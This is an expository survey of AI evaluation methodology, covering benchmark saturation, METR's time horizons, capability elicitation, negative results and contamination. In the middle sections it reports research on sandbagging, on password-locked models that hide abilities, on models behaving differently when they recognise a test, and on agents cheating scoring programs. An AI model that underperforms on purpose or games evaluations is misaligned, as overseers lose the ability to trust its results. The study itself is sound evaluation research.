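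Akhtar and colleagues recalculated their index for all 60 benchmarks using n in place of √n. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. Their main result, that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, therefore depends heavily on how they set up the formula. The index is much better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for putting them into categories.

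The index also does not measure how close the scores are to the maximum. On TaxEval v2, a set of more than 1,500 tax questions, Stanford HAI found that the top 15 models scored between 74% and 77%. The index for these scores would be about 0.98, although each model gets about a quarter of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues discuss this separately as stagnation and point out that a new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

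Of the properties examined together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The age trend on its own was not statistically significant, though. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% of those released in the previous two years to 55% of those more than five years old. The 43% is the more worrying figure for the question of speed, because those benchmarks were saturated, by this measure, within two years of release. The result on size is partly built into the formula, which gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. But larger tests can detect smaller differences, so adding questions is still sensible.

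Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to be less saturated than others of a similar age.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Any test of fixed difficulty eventually becomes too easy. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tries to avoid this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which has no maximum. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

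METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so that one attempt of one hour and another of four hours give a length of two hours. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

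where t is the length of the task for people and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For example, if β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

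The human times are the weakest part of the method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the original GPT-4's by 35%, mostly because METR had changed the tasks.

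These problems affect the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

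Critics also object that the tasks are unlike real jobs. METR itself rejects the reading that AI may soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often suggest it. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, while most jobs involve other people, unstated background knowledge and results that a program cannot score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It compares its contractors to new hires who do not yet know the project, so an experienced employee might need far less time for the same work.

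This objection limits what anyone can conclude from a given horizon and suggests that the growth may be narrower than the chart implies, but it doesn't show that the growth is an illusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers automatically in those fields and so train models on them directly. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's trend far exceed what OpenAI and Google observe in their own research.

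### METR's tasks run out

METR's experience in 2026 is the clearest case of models advancing faster than a test could be updated, because METR foresaw the problem and still could not keep up. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks in its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, so it had to build more. The January revision had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. All the added tasks came from METR's existing collection and had since passed its quality checks.

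A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes what happened when METR, where Cotra works, tested it. The set included 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks that it always failed, METR could no longer tell where its limit was:

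| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

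In November METR published results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that those of public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

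METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Progress is clearly faster now, but it is less clear that it is still accelerating. In January, METR's revised data already gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and the new figure of about 110 days lies between the two.

The November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also states that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on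 this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but either way the models are not yet good at designing tests. If they become good at it, researchers might be able to build tests much faster.

### What happens during a year of test-building

If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Suppose a team starts a new test when the best models have a horizon of five hours. It chooses tasks that take people 20 hours, which those models would complete 20% of the time if β is 1. It then spends a year writing the tasks, timing people on them and checking the scoring.

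| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Horizon when the test is ready | 16 hours | 50 hours |
| Success rate on the 20-hour tasks | 45% | 72% |
| Task length that would give 20% success | 66 hours | 200 hours |

At the slower rate, the test is in the middle of its useful range when the team finishes it, but at the faster rate, models can already do most of it by then. The team could avoid this by aiming for 200-hour tasks from the start, but no current model could come close to finishing them, so the team would have little chance to find the faults that appear when a capable agent tries them.

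Timing people on such tasks would also be very expensive. If three people each attempted 30 tasks of 200 hours, they would need 18,000 hours in total, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. A richer organisation could hire more people to work in parallel, but each attempt would still take five working weeks, and failed attempts would not give METR a completion time.

Very long tasks may not be the right thing to measure. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, while a month-long software project often consists of smaller, fairly separate jobs. If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any length by splitting them up and keeping good records. Cotra expects this will not fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long and difficult task. A colleague has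 suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead. Evaluators would then have to start collecting human times again, this time for teams.

### Forecasts that went out of date

Cotra's forecasts show the trouble a test can cause once models outgrow it. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being below 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours.

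The revision was understandable, because the estimate for the best model had gone from five hours to 12 in less than three months. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. But METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is very close to the January forecast and far from the revised one. The comparison is imperfect because METR used new tasks and the year had not ended. Cotra had also doubted that METR would be able to measure the true figure by then. Still, the revision relied partly on a measurement compatible with anything from five to 66 hours.

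The first forecast may have been about right, but nobody could tell from the available test. An overtaken forecast like this one is therefore not clear evidence that AI is moving too fast for anyone to follow, although people often cite such forecasts that way. An inadequate test is a less dramatic problem than runaway progress, but it is just as awkward for someone who has to decide by a set date whether a model is safe to release.

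### How long evaluators get with each model

A developer can always allow more time for testing between training and release by delaying the release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months for GPT-4, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation saves time on existing tests but helps less when testers need to explore what a model can do. Even six months did not guarantee a good test, since ARC Evals never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released.

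METR says a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although running the tasks should take about a day. Before the run, METR has to set up access to the model, try it on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold that suits it. During the run, the software may break or a task may turn out to need repair. Afterwards, METR checks whether the agent had enough compute to finish, and people review the runs in which it may have cheated the scoring program.

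That was manageable when a leading developer released a major model once or twice a year. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. A single team following METR's procedure could barely keep up with Google and would have no time for OpenAI or Anthropic. Testing only one model from each generation could miss improvements within that generation. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

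METR says that its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases. Its page from May 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no time horizon. The delay varies a lot for the models it does cover. METR posted a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the day after Anthropic released the model, so it must have had access beforehand. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and METR added its result in February 2026. By then Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.6, so anyone comparing the leading models already needed another result.

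More time and access help, but they don't guarantee that outsiders can check the conclusions. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Too little time, or too few valid tests?

One objection is that evaluators mainly lack valid tests, so extra weeks with a model would not help much. Repeating an invalid test makes its results more precise without making them measure the right thing. GPT-4's testers had months, and the model's scores still did not show how useful it would be to a lawyer or a programmer. In 2023, when models were improving more slowly than they are now, Bowman already knew of no fully satisfactory test.

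Akhtar and colleagues' advice also mostly concerns design. They recommend larger or harder tests, regular updates, published measures of uncertainty, and a rule, set in advance, for when to retire a benchmark. None of these requires developers to slow down. They also stress that saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and the best models all score nearly perfectly, the models have learned to do the task and researchers can move on.

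This reply seems right about 2023, but it does not fully explain 2026. METR knew reasonably clearly what it wanted to measure, and its method had worked for several years. It ran short of tasks because the models improved faster than it could find, time and check new ones. Validity also takes time to establish, because researchers have to follow people who use a model in an office to find out whether a test predicts how it performs there. If such a study takes seven months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models will have roughly four times the horizon of the model studied by the time the results come in.

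The problem is worse for work whose quality only becomes clear later. A program can check a piece of code within minutes, but it may take a year to find out whether a laboratory chose a good research direction. METR can ask experts to judge a model's proposal in the meantime, as it did with the evaluation designs, but the result then depends on how well they judge. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

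## How testing can miss abilities a model has

Even an evaluator with a good test and plenty of time can record a failure on a task the model could have done. The failure shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions. A success is strong evidence of ability, unless the grader is faulty or the model has memorised the answer.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that effectively supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English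 dictionary. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one.

### Prompts

Early in 2023, researchers at Microsoft gave GPT-4 medical exam questions with a deliberately simple prompt, and it did well. That November, a team that included some of the same people raised its accuracy without retraining it. Its score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, rose by nine points to just over 90% (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*).

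For each test question, a program found the most similar questions in a separate practice set and put them in the prompt with their answers. The prompt also included step-by-step explanations of those answers, which GPT-4 had written in advance so that doctors didn't have to. GPT-4 then answered the test question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program combined the answers.

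A tester who tries enough prompts may find one that happens to suit the test questions and no others. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions and did not look at them until they had finished designing the method. GPT-4 did slightly better on these questions than on the rest, so the gain was probably real.

Skill at prompting one model does not fully carry over to another. Schiefer noticed big differences between prompting GPT-4 and prompting Claude, and pointed out that a developer's own staff know best how to get results from its models. Outside auditors need the staff's help but should not get too close to them.

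### Tools and scaffolds

Mathematics provides an even larger example from 2023. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, compared several ways of using GPT-4 on MATH, a benchmark of difficult school mathematics problems:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter, which can write and run programs | 69.7% |
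| The same, told to check its answer with a program | 73.5% |
| The same, with a weighted vote over 16 solutions | 84.3% |

Someone who saw only the first row would have thought that GPT-4 failed most of these problems. Code Interpreter was a separate version of GPT-4, so OpenAI's changes to the model may explain part of the jump to 69.7%. But Zhou and colleagues also tested that version with different limits on running code. It scored 6.9 points higher when it could run one program per problem than when it could run none, and higher still with no limit, because it could then revise its method after a program gave a strange result. Asking it to check its answers in words alone did not help.

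Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to put such gains on a common scale. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), they asked how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing C performs as well with some new technique as a plain model trained with computing C′, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is

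C′/C.

Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had been trained with about 20 times as much computing. Learning to use tools therefore improved Toolformer's scores on those tests at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computing would have. Davidson and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training computing more than 5-fold, and some to more than 20-fold, while the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training.

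Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single one of these estimates. A large gain on one test may not carry over to others. OpenAI's method of training GPT-3 to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, so a tester in 2026 would not get the same gains by adding them. The paper is still good evidence that GPT-4-era scores left a lot of room for improvement, which is roughly what Clark meant by a capability overhang.

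### Computing at test time

Current models can work on a problem for a very long time, so testers have to set a limit, usually on the total number of tokens the model reads and writes during the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of raising that limit. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. When a model's notes grew too long, the software running the model replaced the older ones with a summary. The model could submit any number of answers.

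| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

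The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks show little gain from extra computing mainly because testers already allow so much of it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work on this question, reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the exception, since a limit more than 600 times higher made almost no difference. A model can run its code to see whether it works, but it has no comparable way to check its medical advice.

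Low token limits distort results most on long tasks, because they cut those tasks off first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week of work. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

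Time horizons also depend on the token limit. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate from about two hours to about 14 hours. It also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Some of the disagreement about how fast AI is improving may therefore come from testers setting different token limits.

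Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating every gain from more computing alike. A bigger job takes a person more hours too, and if the agent's cost stays the same fraction of the person's, the agent is just doing more work. This seems to explain much of the improvement AISI saw with more computing. A test that stops an agent after 2.5 million tokens on a 20-hour task may therefore record a failure on work the agent could have finished with more tokens.

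However, more computing does not make up for every weakness. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that returns diminish and eventually plateau for models from every period it examined. By its estimate, a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much at test time to compensate. An earlier AISI study of simulated network attacks found no plateau between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and results improved by up to 59%. The point where results plateau evidently depends on the task and the model, so testers have to look for it each time. Brown's 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes reporting performance as a curve against computing instead of as a single number.

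### Repeated attempts

Testers can also spend computing on starting again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester who runs the task once will usually record a failure, even though someone who runs it 20 times will probably see a success.

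The formula applies to one task with a fixed chance of success, and can mislead people who apply it to an average. A model that scores 5% on a benchmark might have a 5% chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in 20 and never solve the others. In the second case, its score after 20 tries is still 5%. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget across ten separate tries and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with the split budget because they made better use of one long try.

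Extra tries are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run each version of a program against tests, and a mathematician can have a computer check a proof. A patient given 20 diagnoses, one of them correct, is no better off without a way to tell which one it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores on most benchmarks fell. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

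### The Capability Frontier study

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, took repeated attempts much further. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and calculated how well people could do by combining all the models. The 82% in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is a reduction in errors, and does not mean that benchmarks detect less than a fifth of what models can do. It depends on a selector that always picks a correct answer when there is one.

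The comparison starts from the best single model on each benchmark, which got 82.4% right on average. Fowler and colleagues first imagined sending every question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Accuracy rose to 88.8%, and the error rate fell by an average of 54%. They then imagined asking every model k times and keeping a correct answer whenever there was one. If model l answers question n correctly with probability π(n, l), the expected score on that question is

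1 − ∏ₗ (1 − π(n, l))^k,

where the product is the chance that every try by every model fails. This is the formula for repeated attempts again, extended to many models. With k at 10, accuracy reached 95.2% and the error rate fell by an average of 82%.

That average overstates the improvement. Across all questions, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a 73% reduction. The published figure is higher because it weights every benchmark equally, so eliminating the last 2.6% of errors on an easy programming test counts as a 100% reduction. The average cost per question also rose from 17 cents to $9.34.

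The perfect selector is a bigger problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses will include the right answer 94% of the time, and a perfect selector will always pick it. The study's combined score on GPQA Diamond was 100%, but with 210 answers to choose from, that score is little evidence of scientific knowledge.

During a test, the answer key can be used to pick out the correct answers from a model's many tries. In real use there is no answer key, so the answers have to be picked some other way, which will sometimes lead to mistakes. These mistakes matter most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model is right on 5% of its tries, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries, the checker will accept 50 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones, so only about half of the answers it accepts will be correct.

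Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a free and perfect judge, and that the frontier is not a deployment strategy. Elsewhere they write that the gains are achievable today with straightforward methods, but this is much too strong for the 82%. Achieving the 54% doesn't require judging finished answers, but it does require knowing in advance which model suits each question. Good selectors exist for some kinds of work. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4 Code Interpreter checked its mathematics with a program and marked an answer as verified, the answer was right about 96% of the time.

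### Refusals, obstacles and models that recognise a test

Sometimes a model fails before it has really attempted the task. It may refuse because its safety training leads it to treat the request as harmful, or it may run into a broken tool. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) calls such failures "spurious" if testers could easily fix them and they do not reflect a real limit on the model's capabilities, and separates them from failures with no obvious fix. Both kinds score zero, so testers have to read the record of what the model did to tell them apart.

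A model's refusal to do something harmful is weak evidence that it can't. Greenblatt and colleagues note that many techniques meant to remove dangerous abilities only hide them, and that users regularly find new ways around the restrictions. An evaluator who tests only the safety-trained version may therefore be measuring the strength of the restrictions rather than the model's underlying ability.

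Even when a model does not refuse, its answer may not show what it can do. Schiefer observed that a language model predicts text, often in the character of an assistant, and that testers cannot easily tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's limits or the character's. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2023, Bowman warned that once a model can guess well when people are testing it for harmful behaviour, they cannot rule out that it is behaving well because of the test. For the same reason, a poor score on a test of dangerous abilities might be deliberate. Better prompts and larger budgets may not help here, because they rely on the model trying to do well.

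### Further training and its dilemma

An evaluator who can change the model's weights can also fine-tune it on examples of the task done well. Bowman thought this could get past the problem of character, since enough examples can teach a model almost any behaviour. But if the model still does badly after training on only a handful of examples, it may have an ability that the training failed to bring out. With hundreds of thousands of examples, it may simply learn to reproduce them, which shows only that it can learn the task.

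Greenblatt and colleagues studied models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In programming, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because one letter carries much less information than a worked answer. Four examples are too few to teach a model to program, so a large improvement after four is good evidence that the model already had the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026)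 attempts a more general approach, offering formal definitions to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability from fine-tuning that teaches one.

The method can still miss abilities. When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, it stayed below its true level however many examples it saw. This is a serious limitation for the most capable models, because people may be unable to demonstrate what such a model can do. Evaluators who can recognise good answers can reward those instead, which often worked when the model's first attempts were good enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model may do a task best with a strategy people don't use, so that training it to copy people makes it worse. The experiment may also generalise only partly, because Greenblatt and colleagues used training to add the password,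 and an ability that training has recently hidden may be unusually easy for more training to recover.

Fine-tuning remains the most common way of recovering deliberately hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Many outside evaluators cannot use it because developers may not give them the necessary access. ARC Evals, for instance, could not fine-tune GPT-4.

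### What an evaluator can claim after a negative result

If a model fails all n independent tries at a task, the evaluator can calculate the highest chance of success per try that is still reasonably compatible with that result. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible chance per try | Resulting chance of a success in 100 tries |
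|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |

These are upper limits, and the true chance may well be zero. But the table shows that a short run of failures rules out little when other people will have many more tries than the evaluator did. The limits also account only for luck, and apply only if the others use the same prompt, tools and budget.

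Evaluators can make a negative result much stronger by checking other explanations for it. They can raise the token limit until the model stops solving new tasks, which is how AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget". On The Last Ones, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before it ran out of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. That is better evidence than a low score from a model that was still making progress when the tester stopped it. But a poor scaffold can also make a model stop improving, so evaluators should try other scaffolds, read the failed runs and, if they have access, fine-tune the model on good demonstrations.

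Testing the simpler skills that a task requires also helps. The 2023 models had trouble with five steps in a row, and Schiefer took this as evidence that they could not carry out a complicated deception. This is more convincing than a failed attempt at the deception itself, because a different prompt might change the model's approach, but any approach would still need several steps in a row.

An evaluator who has done all this can reasonably claim that people with similar tools, skill and money are unlikely to get the model to do the task. The claim does not cover people who have a better scaffold next year or can fine-tune a stolen copy, so METR (2024) suggests leaving a safety margin. An evaluator who ran the task once, with one prompt and a low token limit, can safely claim only that the model failed on that attempt.

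## How scores can come out too high

Scores can come out too high when a model has already seen the answers or a grader accepts work it should reject. Developers can also raise a score by training a model for a particular test or by publishing only their best results. Any of these can make a score overstate the model's ability on the kind of task the test contains, regardless of how closely that task resembles real work.

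### How test questions get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. It can happen by accident. Researchers put a benchmark on the web, people copy it and discuss the answers, and developers later collect those pages as training text. Sometimes the answers were public before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench takes its bugs from open-source projects that had already fixed them. Codeforces, a programming-contest site whose problems OpenAI used to test GPT-4, publishes competitors' solutions after each contest.

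Every BIG-Bench file contains a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text meant to help developers recognise the files and leave them out of training data. Parts of BIG-Bench got into GPT-4's training data anyway. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) points out that canary strings work only if developers know about them and choose to act on them.

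How much a leak matters depends on how good the model already is. Suppose that a share c of the questions has leaked, that the model answers all of these correctly, and that its true accuracy is a. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)a.

If a model's true accuracy is 60% and a fifth of the questions leak, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. The inflation is c(1 − a), so the same leak adds less to a stronger model's score:

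| True accuracy | Score if a fifth of the questions leak | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 16 points |
| 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| 95% | 96% | 1 point |

A leak that affects every model equally therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the others and that the model has memorized every leaked answer. The inflation is smaller if the model has memorized only some of them, and larger if the leaked questions are mostly ones it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

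### GPT-4 on old and new programming problems

Outsiders cannot search a secret training set, but they often know roughly when it ends. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. Soon after the model's release, the programmer Horace He pointed out that it had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed down the dates in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021, but none of those they tried from after 12 September. When they gave it a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

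These samples are small, and the newer problems might have been harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore ran a much larger study, using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and mathematical puzzles from the site Project Euler. They compared how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code, with GPT-4's success on the problem, allowing for its official difficulty rating. Among problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often, but there was no significant link among later problems. If widely shared problems were just easier for GPT-4, the link should have continued past the cutoff. Newer problems had had less time to spread on GitHub, which would make a weak link harder to detect, but memorisation still seems by far the best explanation.

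None of this inflated the Codeforces result in OpenAI's technical report, because OpenAI used recent problems. GPT-4's very poor result on them was probably more informative than a good result on old problems would have been.

For most of the other exams, outsiders could not clearly separate old questions from new ones, so they had to rely on OpenAI's own check. For each question, OpenAI took three random stretches of 50 characters and searched the training data for an exact match. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers.

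### Rewritten tests and recalled answers

Another way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new test, GSM1k, and several model families did worse on it at almost every size. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions tended to drop more, which suggests that contamination was at least part of the cause.

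The strongest models, however, showed little or no drop, and even the worst-affected model families could solve many of the new problems. This is good evidence that high scores don't come from memorization alone. It is weaker evidence for harder tests, because the strongest models could already solve most school-mathematics problems. If a model can already answer 95% of the questions on a test, leaking a fifth of them would raise its score by only one point. The same leak could raise its score much more on a test that it mostly fails.

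A tester can also ask a model to recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, with 15 turns to try different approaches. All three models recalled details of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced details of the bug report and the official fix word for word.

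Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice test questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could do this, although knowing the subject helps little. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), an essay arguing that human-level AI is impossible, cites this result and a review of 55 studies of contamination. The review concluded that no detection method was consistently reliable across types of contamination and levels of access to the model.

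Recall proves that a model has seen a question, but not that its score is too high, since it might have solved the problem anyway. Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argues that models cannot have memorised the answers, because scores on such benchmarks start near zero even though the data is already public. This is a fair point about the models of 2023, for which having the repairs in the training data was clearly not enough to score well. But low early scores don't rule out memorisation by later models, some of which can recite repairs exactly. Later models are better at memorising their training data, which probably also included more copies and discussions of the benchmark.

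### Faulty questions and graders

Even if no questions leak, the answer key or the grader may be wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for such faults in nine popular benchmarks. Models that do well on the whole test should also tend to do better on any sound question, so a question that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong may be faulty. Truong and colleagues used this pattern to choose the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark, which experts then checked. In the worst benchmark, 84% of the 50 had real faults.

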